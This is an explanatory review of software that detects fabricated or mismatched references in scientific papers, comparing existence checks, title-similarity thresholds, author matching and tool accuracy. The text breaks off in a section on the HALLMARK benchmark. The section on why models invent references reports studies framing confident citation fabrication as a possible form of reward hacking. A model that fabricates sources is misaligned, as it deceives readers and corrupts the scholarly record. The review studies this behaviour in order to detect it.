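# Automated detection of fabricated references and unsupported claims in scientific manuscripts

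## What goes wrong in references and claims

A scientific paper rests partly on the work it cites and partly on its own data, and software can look for faults in both. Journals, conferences and individual researchers now run programs over manuscripts to find references to works that do not exist, statements that the cited source does not support, claims that contradict the paper's own numbers, and traces of businesses that mass-produce fraudulent papers. Most of these faults are older than generative AI, but automated checking became urgent once authors began drafting with large language models, because these programs, such as ChatGPT, write by predicting the next piece of text and sometimes cite papers that do not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 such references across four large collections of papers for 2025 alone.

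### References and the databases behind them

A reference credits the people who did earlier work and lets readers find it. It usually lists the authors, title, journal or conference, year and page numbers, and often a digital object identifier (DOI). A DOI is a permanent string of characters, beginning with "10.", that a publisher registers for a single work. A resolver uses the DOI to find the work's current web page, even if the publisher has moved it. An invented DOI usually leads nowhere, while one copied from another paper leads to the wrong article.

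A program can check a reference against several databases. Crossref, a non-profit, registers DOIs for publishers, who deposit the title, authors and other details, so its coverage is thin for works without a Crossref DOI, including many older books, theses and workshop papers. OpenAlex is a free catalogue that merges Crossref's records with those of repositories and other sources. Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, holds abstracts and citation links as well as the basic details. Google Scholar crawls the web and probably has the widest coverage, but it has no official interface for programs to query. Some of its entries, tagged CITATION, come only from other papers' reference lists, so a nonexistent paper can acquire a record because somebody cited it. Tay discusses one such paper, which had gathered 43 citations, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in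 2025*.

### The kinds of fault

A *fabricated reference* is a reference to a work that does not exist, whatever the cause. It is also called a hallucinated, ghost or phantom citation. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, found a clear case in a 2025 paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, supposedly published in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. No database lists the cited work, and its authors' names are very generic.

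Other fabricated references are more convincing because some of their parts are real. The entry that Tay discusses names two researchers who published on roughly that topic and at roughly that time, but who did not write the cited paper. This is a *chimeric reference*, a fabricated reference assembled from pieces of genuine publications. In biomedical papers, the real piece is sometimes an identifier that is attached to an invented title and leads to an unrelated article.

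A *metadata error* is a wrong detail in a reference to a real work. For example, one 2021 conference paper cited an article by Kenny and Keane as "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". The authors and venue were correct, but the article's actual title is much longer, and Xu and colleagues found it only after an extensive manual search.

Errors can be hard to distinguish from fabrications. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, report a model that paired the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper (PubMed is the main index of biomedical literature). They counted this as a partial match, not a fabrication. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, classifies wrong details as an ordinary error if they still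 point to the same work and as a fabrication if they identify a different real work. Two studies that each used one of these rules could report different fabrication rates for the same reference list.

In an *unsupported citation*, the work exists and the details may all be correct, but the source does not support the statement. In *Differences in link hallucination and source comprehension across different large language models*, Caulfield looked up a citation to a 14-month trial of treatments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In the trial's initial results, closely supervised and more frequent doses of stimulants had worked best for the participating schoolchildren. Caulfield judged that the citation severely misrepresented the study. No database lookup would catch this error, because the study exists, so a person or program has to read it.

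A paper can also contradict itself, which a reader can detect without consulting other sources. For example, an abstract might report that 80% of patients improved, while the results table lists 42 out of 60, which is 70%.

*Paper mills* are businesses that produce and sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, or places on their author lists. The manuscripts' references may be sound, but their wording is often odd. For example, a manuscript may say "counterfeit consciousness" instead of "artificial intelligence" because the mill ran copied text through software that replaces words with synonyms to get past plagiarism checks.

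### Errors older than language models

In August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, a paper at the USENIX Security conference cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as part of the 2021 proceedings of another conference. Xu and colleagues went through those proceedings and found no such paper. They do not know where the reference came from. Some untraceable references may point to internal documents that outsiders cannot see.

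Copying explains many of the older errors. Sixteen papers at three AI conferences cite the paper on AugMix, a well-known method, under a subtitle the paper never had. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that many machine-learning conferences use for peer review, returned the wrong title, and Xu and colleagues identify it as the probable source. Of the 94 researchers in their survey, 41.5% admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

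Language models add new errors. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models a set of passages with a reference missing and asked each model to supply it. In 50 of the passages, the original published reference was fabricated. The models' answers for these barely resembled the earlier fabrications, with an average title similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 and matching identifiers in 0.1% of cases. A blacklist of known fabrications would therefore have caught almost none of the new ones.

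### How a model comes to invent a reference

A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. References in that text follow a regular pattern of surname, initial, title, venue and year. When a user asks for a source, a model without search access continues this pattern with names and terms that tend to occur together in the field. The reference for a famous paper appears many times in the training text, so the most likely continuation is the correct one. For an obscure paper, no continuation is much more likely than the others, and the model may combine one group's names with a title that resembles another group's work.

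The measurements fit this account. The references that recurred most often when Xu and colleagues repeated their requests were well-known papers, such as U-Net in computer vision. The share of invented references rose with the year on the reference, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.8% for 2025, a year about which the tested models' training data contained little or no text. Accuracy also varies within a single reference. When a model tested by Topaz and colleagues identified a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8%, but a correct author list only 51.7%. The incorrect lists usually had the right first author and invented co-authors. One plausible reason is that running text shortens most author lists to the first author and "et al.", so the first author's name appears in the training data far more often than the others.

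A model could reply that it has no source, but models seldom do, partly because of how developers score them. Naboulsi summarises a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that standard training and testing reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance, so guessing is the better policy even when a model has no relevant information.

Naboulsi then tested openly available models at successive stages of training, using 900 questions from law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in *base* models, which have only learned to predict text, to 56.7% after *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Adding a request for citations to the prompt sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but reduced it in three of the four base models. The two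 effects differed by 47.8 percentage points in the main analysis and by 41.5 when three more models were included, and a control prompt that asked only for a longer answer did not account for the difference. Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed. It rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

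As Naboulsi acknowledges, the experiment does not show that developers have accidentally trained models to fake their sources. A model that has only learned to follow instructions will also produce citations on request, and, contrary to the prediction, fabrication did not rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. The models were also fairly small, with 8 to 72 billion parameters.

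A model that can search an index can copy a record instead of reconstructing one from memory, which removes the main cause of fabricated references. It can still make errors, however. The model may answer without searching, or produce a reference anyway when the search returns nothing useful. It may take a title from the record but supply the co-authors itself. It can also copy a reference correctly but misdescribe what the source found, which results in an unsupported citation rather than a fabricated reference.

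Commercial legal research tools search a database of cases before answering, yet an often-cited study of 2024 tools, quoted by Naboulsi, found hallucinations in 17 to 33% of their answers. That count included false statements about real cases as well as invented cases. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* dismisses both the figures as a guide to present products, which it considers much better, and the idea that retrieval has ended the problem. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from search in their own test, but that result deserves little weight because they switched search on through a third-party service, which may not have activated the developers' full search tools.

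An invented reference reaches a journal only if an author leaves it in the manuscript. Retraction Watch's *librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) quotes a psychologist who used AI, among other tools, over five years of drafting. She said that each round of refinement introduced nonexistent sources, and that she deleted some but kept others to verify later in case they were real but hard to find. By her account, she then sent the journal the wrong draft.

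### How often models fabricate, and how fast that is changing

Xu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They asked 13 models, all released between December 2024 and September 2025, for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. They requested 375,440 references in total and could extract 331,809. A program searched bibliographic databases and the web for each title and found no sufficiently close match for 50.3%. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.8% and GPT-5 at 50.9%. A manual check of 400 supposed fabrications confirmed 392. Rates also varied by field, even for the best model. DeepSeek fabricated 2.6% of its references in computer vision and 52.5% in the field that collects miscellaneous topics. People rarely ask for 30 references at once when they write, and Xu and colleagues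 present their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate for everyday use.

Topaz and colleagues set a task closer to real drafting. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. The models fabricated a reference in 55.4% of the 24,518 responses. Among the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. The only other model that declined often was Claude Haiku 4.5.

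A more recent test suggests a much steeper fall in fabricated citations. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) re-ran 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews in 2023 and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, though some other models still fabricated some. Queen and Zou class this finding and 21 of the others as expired. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the result as showing that the best current models have a fabrication rate at or near zero.

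This seems right for those models on that task, but "expired" means only that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less, and a fifth of 55% is still 11%. The same re-test found that hallucination in niche subjects had weakened but not expired.

The two 2026 results are less contradictory than they look, because the tests used different models and tasks. The newest models in the biomedical test date from May, while the re-test includes models from as late as September. A model writing a literature review can choose to cite only works it reproduces reliably, but a model filling in a missing citation needs a particular kind of paper. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing citation had been a fabrication, so there may have been no obvious real paper to cite. The results suggest that leading models now rarely invent references when they pick their own sources,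 but that older or smaller models still often do when they must produce a source for a specific claim from memory.

Published rates also lag behind the technology. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), an analysis of 1,845 publications that compare language models, reports that the tested models had a median age of 15.6 months when the studies appeared online. Rates for older models may still be relevant to checking manuscripts, because not all authors switch to the newest model, and a paper submitted today may contain references that an older model generated a year ago.

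### How to measure a checker

A *flag* is a checker's report that something may be wrong, before a person has confirmed it. Four numbers describe how far to trust flags, and we can illustrate them with counts from a small experiment. Xu and colleagues asked Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 model to judge 100 references, 50 valid and 50 invalid.

| | Flagged as invalid | Accepted as valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
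| Invalid references | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Valid references | 44 | 6 | 50 |

*Recall* is the share of real problems that the checker flags. ERNIE flagged all 50, so its recall was 100%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags, which was 44 of 50, or 88%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, which was 50 of 94, or 53%. The *base rate* is the share of all checked items that have the problem, which the experimenters had set at 50%. ERNIE's perfect recall is worth very little because it also flagged most of the sound items.

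Precision depends heavily on the base rate, and real reference lists contain far fewer bad entries than this one. Suppose a much better checker, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, is run on 10,000 references, of which 100 are fabricated. It would flag 90 of the fabricated references and 198 of the 9,900 sound ones. More than two thirds of its 288 flags would be false alarms.

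## Checking whether a cited work exists

An existence check compares each entry in a reference list with records of published work and flags entries with no match. CiteVerifier, an open-source program that Xu and colleagues wrote for their study, follows the usual order. It extracts the references from a paper, splits each into a title, authors and other fields, searches several sources for the title, and scores how closely the best result matches it. Other checkers also look up the DOI, compare the authors, or both.

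A mistake at any of these steps can leave a genuine reference without a match. An *unmatched reference* (one for which the checker found no record) may be fabricated, but it may also be missing from the databases or badly extracted. Fabrications are rare in real reference lists, so a checker's flags are unreliable unless it first rules out the other two explanations.

### Extracting the references

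Most checkers start from a PDF, which records where each character is on the page but usually not which characters form a reference. CiteVerifier uses GROBID, an open-source program that locates the reference section, separates the entries and labels their parts. Two-column layouts, unusual fonts and entries that continue on the next page cause errors such as lost spaces, broken words or merged references.

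İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, traced how such errors affected an earlier version of the same audit, which used the PDFs of 50 survey papers on language models. The program recovered no references from 16 of the papers. From the others, it collected fragments of tables and captions, which matched no publication. Where the PDF text had lost the space after a DOI, the program included the next words in the DOI. These overlong DOIs did not resolve, and the audit counted them as fabricated.

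For the corrected version, İlter read the references from the papers' LaTeX source. LaTeX is a typesetting language common in mathematics and computer science, and its files keep each reference as a separate entry. arXiv, a preprint server used in these fields, distributes the files with many papers. This method recovered references from all 50 surveys, but the entries for 18 real works were still damaged, some because they contained unexpanded macros, which are shorthand commands that authors define themselves. The method does not help with the many manuscripts written in Word, and reviewers often receive only a PDF.

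### Splitting an entry into fields

A reference is a single run of text in one of many styles, and the checker has to identify the title within it. GROBID and similar programs treat this as a labelling task. *HALLUCITECHECKER* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool that gives every word one of 18 labels, including author, title, journal and pages. If the labels are off by a few words, the extracted title may include the journal's name or stop at a colon, which makes both the search and the comparison less reliable.

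Poor splitting can also produce false matches. If a program compares the whole reference with a database, instead of just the title, the conference name can match the record for the conference's entire proceedings. To prevent this, İlter added a rule that the program compares only the title whenever it has extracted one.

If every search fails, CiteVerifier uses a language model, Qwen3-Flash, to parse the raw text again into a fixed template, then repeats the searches. This can recover a badly extracted entry, but the model might also correct a wrong title while copying it and so hide an error that the checker should find.

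### Looking up the identifier

A DOI or arXiv number is the quickest part of a reference to check because it points to a single record. CiteVerifier does not use identifiers, but İlter's program starts with them. It first checks whether the DOI exists in the Handle System, the registry behind all DOIs, including those not issued by Crossref. If it does, the program retrieves the registered title and compares it with the cited one. A similarity of at least 85% confirms the reference, and one below 50% marks the identifier as belonging to a different work. If the DOI check is inconclusive, the program tries the arXiv number and then searches Crossref and OpenAlex for the title.

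A Columbia University system for biomedical papers also began with the identifier, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. It fetched the record from PubMed or Crossref and compared it with the cited details. After some filtering, it searched for the remaining suspicious references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It recorded a reference error if it found the work under another identifier, and a fabrication if it found nothing. This method can't check references that lack an identifier.

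Identifiers often fail for mundane reasons. Rao and Callison-Burch measured the accuracy of each field in BibTeX entries, the format in which LaTeX users store references, across 931 papers. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that the DOI was consistently the least accurate field. ACM, a large computing society and publisher, displays strings beginning with 10.5555 on its website as if they were DOIs, but they cannot work because nobody has registered them. Renamed papers also cause false mismatches, because arXiv's API gives only the latest title. İlter's program therefore compares the cited title with the first version's title as well.

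An identifier that does not resolve is weak evidence of fabrication. If it does resolve, the checker still needs to compare the title and authors with those in the citation, because the identifier may belong to a different work.

### Searching by title

CiteVerifier relies on the title. It tries four steps in turn and stops as soon as one of them produces a match:

1. It looks in a local cache of references that it has already checked.
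2. It searches a downloaded copy of DBLP, a free catalogue of computer-science publications, and then Google Scholar, which it reaches through a third-party service.
3. It runs a general web search, which may find technical reports and very new preprints.
4. It has the language model re-read the entry and repeats the searches with the new fields.

If all four fail, it classifies the reference as invalid. This order keeps costs down because a local search is nearly free and is enough for most references.

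Each additional source reduces false alarms but gives a fabricated reference another chance to match. Xu and colleagues found a 2024 security paper that cited "Detail enhancement analysis based hardware Trojan detection using thermal maps". The only trace of this article is in Google Scholar's citation records, and its volume and page numbers do not fit the journal that supposedly published it. A checker that accepts such records would pass the reference. A web search may likewise find the title in another paper's reference list. If the program caches the match, it will accept the same title next time without searching.

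### How close two titles must be

Titles rarely match character for character, so checkers need a measure of similarity. The usual one is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, gives the standard formula for converting it into a score:

similarity(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

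Here lev(a, b) is the distance between titles a and b, and |a| and |b| are their lengths in characters. Identical titles score 1. Programs usually *normalise* the titles first, for example by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation.

CiteVerifier accepts a reference if its best match scores above 0.9, which allows a difference of roughly one or two words in a long title. Xu and colleagues justify this threshold by noting that only 0.4% of the references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of those generated by language models. In the published papers, hyphenation, typing errors and misread characters caused much of the small shortfall from a perfect score.

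The second figure is less informative than it looks, because the study also used the threshold to decide which references were fabricated. The manual check is better evidence, because it also covered 400 accepted references from the models, all of which were real. But the models supplied their references in ready-made fields, and about half were fabricated. Published papers have messier text and far fewer fabrications. Among the 2.2 million published references in the study, a rate of 0.4% would mean about 8,800 low scores. After removing extraction errors, Xu and colleagues still had to check 2,530 flags by hand, and fewer than a third of these were invalid references.

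A fixed threshold is also strict with short titles and lenient with long ones. Two wrong letters are enough to get a 20-character title flagged. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) has a title of 85 characters. Replacing "Language" with "Vision" takes eight edits, so the similarity is 1 − 8/85 = 0.906, and a checker with a threshold of 0.9 would accept a reference to a nonexistent survey of vision models. If the checker removes the spaces first, the title has 74 characters, the similarity falls to 1 − 8/74 = 0.892, and the checker flags the reference.

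İlter guards against such swaps by requiring every substantive word of five or more letters in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record. "Vision" would have none. Omitting a subtitle can also lower the similarity between titles. The shortened "Twin-systems" title from the 2021 conference paper has 42 characters and the real title has 150, so their similarity cannot exceed 0.28 even though the work exists. İlter's program therefore also compares each title with the parts of the other before and after a colon, if the part has at least three substantive words. This matches a title that lacks only its subtitle, but may not match one that also abbreviates its main terms.

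### Comparing the authors

CiteVerifier and HalluCiteChecker compare only titles. Xu and colleagues were looking for works that nobody could trace, not for wrong details. Sakai and colleagues add that references usually give the title in full but often reduce first names to initials, omit middle names or replace most authors with "et al." However, a reference with a real title and invented authors gets a perfect score.

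*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, found 225 suspicious references among those a program had already matched to real ACM publications. Typically, the title belonged to a real paper but the listed authors did not match. Some were probably ordinary mistakes, but a title-only check would have missed most of them.

İlter's program compares the surnames of the first three authors in the best-matching record with the cited authors. It caught only two of the nine chimeric references in the audit. Five had titles so altered that the search no longer found the real work, so there was no author list to compare. The program classed the other two as variant titles by the same authors. Added names can cause this error. For example, one reference kept both real authors from a paper on the CodeMixBench benchmark and added two more. Both real surnames appear in the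 citation, so checking the record's surnames against it reveals no mismatch. Also checking the cited surnames against the record would expose the extra names.

### Searching the web with a language model

A work missing from the databases may still exist as a thesis, a technical report or a recent preprint. A web search can find its title, but a person or program must then decide whether the page describes the cited work. Several checkers use a language model for this.

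Naboulsi added a model that could search the web and open pages because database checks alone agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. The database checks could not distinguish nonexistent works from works missing from the databases, or determine whether a real work supported the claim. The model re-examined the 31,980 citations that these checks had labeled fabricated or unverifiable. The earlier label stood unless the model reached a definite verdict, which then replaced it.

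Restricting the model to these cases saves money but leaves some errors uncorrected. The model never checks a fabricated reference that the database stage wrongly confirmed. A real but obscure work may stay labeled "fabricated" because the model could not find it either.

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models through their web interfaces and found that explicit instructions to search did not reliably produce a verifiable search. In their checker, a separate component queries Google, downloads the top results and passes the text to the model that makes the decision. This leaves a record of the evidence, which an author who disputes a flag would need to see.

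### Reaching a verdict

CiteVerifier labels each reference valid or invalid, and Xu and colleagues relied on people to sort the invalid ones. Nearly a fifth of the references it flagged in published papers turned out to be websites, blogs, code repositories and other non-academic sources. The sorting took 16 research assistants about a month, so a journal without that many staff would need more informative output from the tool.

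İlter uses seven outcomes: verified, metadata error, partial match, identifier mismatch, not found, not checked, and grey literature, which covers web pages, software and similar material. Separating "not found" from "not checked" is particularly useful because databases limit how many queries a program may send, and some block programs altogether. During the re-audit, DBLP refused automated requests, and arXiv's title search stopped working partway through. If a checker treats an unanswered query as an empty result, it will flag works as fabricated without having been able to search for them.

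Checkers also disagree about how wrong a reference must be to count as fabricated. *CiteAnchor* (2026) has the systems it compares choose among three answers. A reference is correct if a real work has this title and these authors, even if the year is off by one or the venue is that of the preprint. It is "hallucinated" but recoverable if it refers to a real work but gets the title or authors wrong, and unrecoverable if no unique source fits. *Testing Our Foundations* is more cautious. It required that repeated manual searches fail and that the entry contain demonstrably false details, so a missing author or venue was not enough.

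### Four other designs

RefChecker, the tool behind *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), first looks for each reference in several databases. The tool's project page (Russinovich, *RefChecker*) lists these as Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP and the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers. Only unresolved references go on to the most expensive step, a web search by a language model. If the model finds a more likely source than the first database match, RefChecker compares the reference with that source before deciding whether it is a simple error or a fabrication. This helps because the first match may be a different paper with a similar title. One large scan cost about four cents per paper.

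Russinovich and colleagues count only nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists as hallucinations. They leave out differences in year, venue and publication status, which would otherwise dominate the results. For example, a RefChecker scan of 26 references from *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), with the model's hallucination check switched off, produced 19 warnings and no errors. All 19 warnings came from differences between preprint and published versions or between forms of a venue's name.

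HalluCiteChecker runs entirely on the user's own computer. Sakai and colleagues chose this design because reviewers may breach confidentiality if they upload a manuscript to an outside service, and because some conferences restrict generative AI in reviewing. The tool therefore uses no generative model and searches downloaded copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP. If everyone uses the same version of these databases, an author and a conference organiser will get the same result, which matters if a flag could lead to rejection. On a MacBook Pro, the tool took about seven seconds per paper, six of them spent reading the PDF. The default databases are strong in computing and language research but would leave many references in a medical or history paper unmatched, though users can add their own databases.

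CheckIfExist, Abbonato's web-based tool, first requests three candidate records from Crossref. If the best one scores below 70 out of 100, or if any detail looks wrong, the tool also queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists. Agreement among the sources raises the score, while wrong titles, journals and authors lower it. The user also receives a corrected entry built from the database records.

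The author rule could flag real authors when the databases' coverage is uneven. The published pseudocode confirms an author only if all three databases list that person, and marks everyone else in the databases' lists as suspect. If one database has no record of the paper, every author becomes suspect. Abbonato's prose description is less strict and marks only names that appear in one source or none.

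CiteAudit divides the work among several components called agents. A model that can read images extracts the references from the page. A memory component looks for similar references that have already passed, and accepts a new one immediately if the match is close enough. Otherwise, another component gathers evidence from the web, and a "judge" model compares it with the reference. If the evidence does not confirm the reference, a further component fetches records from Google Scholar, publishers and preprint servers, and the judge model repeats the comparison.

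Shi and colleagues require every field to be consistent. They multiply the results of yes-or-no tests on the title, authors, identifier, venue and year, each scored 1 or 0, so a single failure makes the result 0 and the reference "fake". The rules allow for different forms of a name and for changes between preprint and publication. But a real article with the wrong DOI can still fail, although most readers would call that a metadata error. The memory shortcut is looser. It converts references into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their content, and accepts a cosine similarity above 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. A slightly altered version of a known paper could plausibly pass without any comparison of fields.

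| Tool | Where it searches | What it compares | Use of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteVerifier | Cache, DBLP, Google Scholar, web | Title | Re-reads entries that found no match |
| RefChecker | Five databases, then the web | Title and authors, with warnings for other fields | Searches the web for unresolved references |
| HalluCiteChecker | Local copies of three databases | Title | None |
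| CheckIfExist | Crossref, then Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | Weighted score for title, authors, journal and year | None |
| CiteAudit | Memory, web, then scholarly sites | All main fields, each of which must be consistent | Extract references and judge the evidence |

HalluCiteChecker's restrictions are sensible for a confidential review in computational linguistics. RefChecker looks like the better starting point for a journal that covers many fields, because it combines broad databases with a selective web search. Its narrower definition of a hallucination should also spare authors many accusations over trivial errors.

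### One altered reference, step by step

A fabricated reference in the 2025 survey with the 85-character title shows clearly how these methods differ. The entry attributes "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with GPT-4" to Jiannan Dong, Tao Wang and six others, and gives the arXiv number of *Self-Refine* (2023), a well-known paper on making a language model criticise and rewrite its own output. But that paper's title is "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback", and none of the eight people named wrote it. İlter describes the title as "extended" by "with GPT-4", though in the entry "GPT-4" replaces "Self-Feedback".

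This reference will pass a check that only tests whether the identifier works. A reader who follows the link may also accept it, because the link leads to a paper on the right topic whose title begins with the same four words as the cited title.

The similarity score for the two titles depends on the formula. Turning "Self-Feedback" into "GPT-4" takes 12 edits, four before the hyphen and eight after it. The longer title has 52 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 12/52 = 0.77. Keeping only letters and digits, as CheckIfExist does, gives 1 − 12/45 = 0.73. Another common formula, often called the Levenshtein ratio, allows only insertions and deletions and divides their number by the combined length of the two titles. It gives 1 − 16/96 = 0.83.

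A threshold of 0.9 flags all three scores, while a threshold of 0.8 flags the first two and accepts the third. All three fall within İlter's range for a partial match, 50% to 85%. The rule about substantive words does not help, because "GPT-4" has too few letters to count as one. CiteVerifier should flag the entry, unless another author has copied it and Google Scholar has created a record of the altered title.

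The mismatch in authors is much clearer than the mismatch in titles. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) cites the same paper with its 16 real authors, from Aman Madaan to Peter Clark, and none of their surnames appear among the eight in the fabricated entry. RefChecker's definition covers such a mismatch regardless of title similarity. CheckIfExist has a rule that subtracts half of the missing author agreement from the title score, so a title similarity of 83% with no shared authors would leave a confidence of only 33%. However, the rule applies only when the title similarity is above 80%, and CheckIfExist's own formula gives 73% here, so the result depends on the tool's other penalties.

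The surest way to detect the fabricated author list in this case is to fetch the paper's record by its arXiv number and compare the authors. The number leads directly to the right record, whereas İlter's second pass searched by title and could fail when the title was altered.

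## How accurate the reference checkers are

Few tests have run these tools on references checked by hand. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) compared five free tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They judged 33 of the references problematic and 71 sound. The tools were RefChecker, CheckIfExist, HalluCiteChecker, Hallucinator (which searches at least eight databases) and HalRef (which compares titles, authors and years across four).

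| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problematic references. For each of four tools, about half of the flags were correct. HalRef's precision was no better than the 32% that would result from flagging all 104 references.

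The comparison is too small to rank the tools. One document supplied 65 of the references and 26 of the problematic ones, so its field and citation style strongly affect the result. Even if we treat the references as independent, RefChecker's 36 false flags are compatible with a false-positive rate from 39% to 62%. Some tools may also have been poorly suited to the documents, since HalRef is designed for PDFs in the layout of the ACL's computational linguistics conferences and HalluCiteChecker's default databases cover mainly computing.

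Badalova and Mayr also defined "problematic" broadly, to include wrong titles, mismatched authors or venues, faulty DOIs and inconsistent publication status, as well as works they could not trace. RefChecker's 97% recall therefore covers all of these faults together, and its recall for fabricated references alone could differ. Some of its 36 false flags may have been warnings about years or venues, which its developers do not count as hallucinations.

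### What the developers report

Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit on a much larger collection of 2,889 real and 467 faulty references from actual papers. In the current version of their paper, from May 2026, CiteAudit caught 444 of the faulty references and flagged 149 of the real ones, a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5.2%. An earlier version reported that CiteAudit caught all 467 faulty references and flagged 100 real ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPTZero, a commercial detection service, each flagged nearly half of the real references in the same test.

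CiteAudit had an advantage because its developers also assembled the test and wrote the labelling rules. Under those rules, a wrong venue or identifier can make a reference "fake". A general model that identifies the cited work may reasonably accept such a reference and be marked wrong. The developers dropped any reference whose status they could not agree on, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

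A second test, in the earlier version of the paper, shows how much the checkers' accuracy depends on the references tested. It used 3,586 real references from clean bibliographic records and 2,500 altered copies. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references in this set, compared with nearly half of those from actual papers. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose from 18% to 47%. Shi and colleagues argue that the artificial set is realistic because GPTZero caught about 72% of the fakes in both sets, but that comparison doesn't cover the real references, where the results diverged.

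Unlike clean records, real reference lists contain abbreviations, typing errors and missing details. When Shi and colleagues replaced CiteAudit's language-model judge with exact string matching, recall stayed at 100%, but precision fell from 86% to 23%.

Some developers have tested only recall. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, evaluated a checker on AtomGPT.org, a website of AI tools for materials science. They gave it 100 fabricated references that GPTZero had found in accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers and that GPTZero's staff had confirmed. The checker labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". Its recall was 94% if a partial match counts as a flag and 66% if it does not. The test contained no sound references, so it could not measure false alarms, and Neralla and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that flagged everything would have scored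 perfectly.

Their analysis of the six misses is more informative than the headline figure. The checker compares each reference with records from Semantic Scholar and calculates a score:

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

Each part runs from 0 to 100, and a total of 80 or more counts as verified. If the program cannot extract the authors or the journal, it uses the title score instead. One fabricated reference had a title score of 100, an author score of 33.3 and no readable journal, so its total was 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3, and it passed. In two other cases the program found no authors, so the title score determined almost all of the total.

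The weights wrongly favour title similarity over author similarity. Across the 100 fabricated references, title similarity averaged 62 and author similarity only 8, so author similarity was a much clearer sign of fabrication. When the author list is missing, the reference should probably go to a person for checking instead of receiving a higher score.

General chatbots can also detect fabricated references. In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) took 100 citations from student dissertations, changed 10 to cite nonexistent works and corrupted the details of another 10. With a structured prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 nonexistent works and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged 9, missing one whose title was very close to that of a real publication. This is encouraging for a free method, but a perfect score on 10 items is compatible with a true recall of about 70%,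 and Ali and Elawady do not report how many of the 80 unaltered citations the models flagged.

### Where the false flags come from

A larger test helps to explain the false alarms. For *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assembled 2,526 references and ran many checkers on them under the same rules. Most of the sound references come from machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023, and most of the faulty ones are altered copies of real references. The main comparison used 1,119 of the 2,526 references, and slightly more than half of those were faulty.

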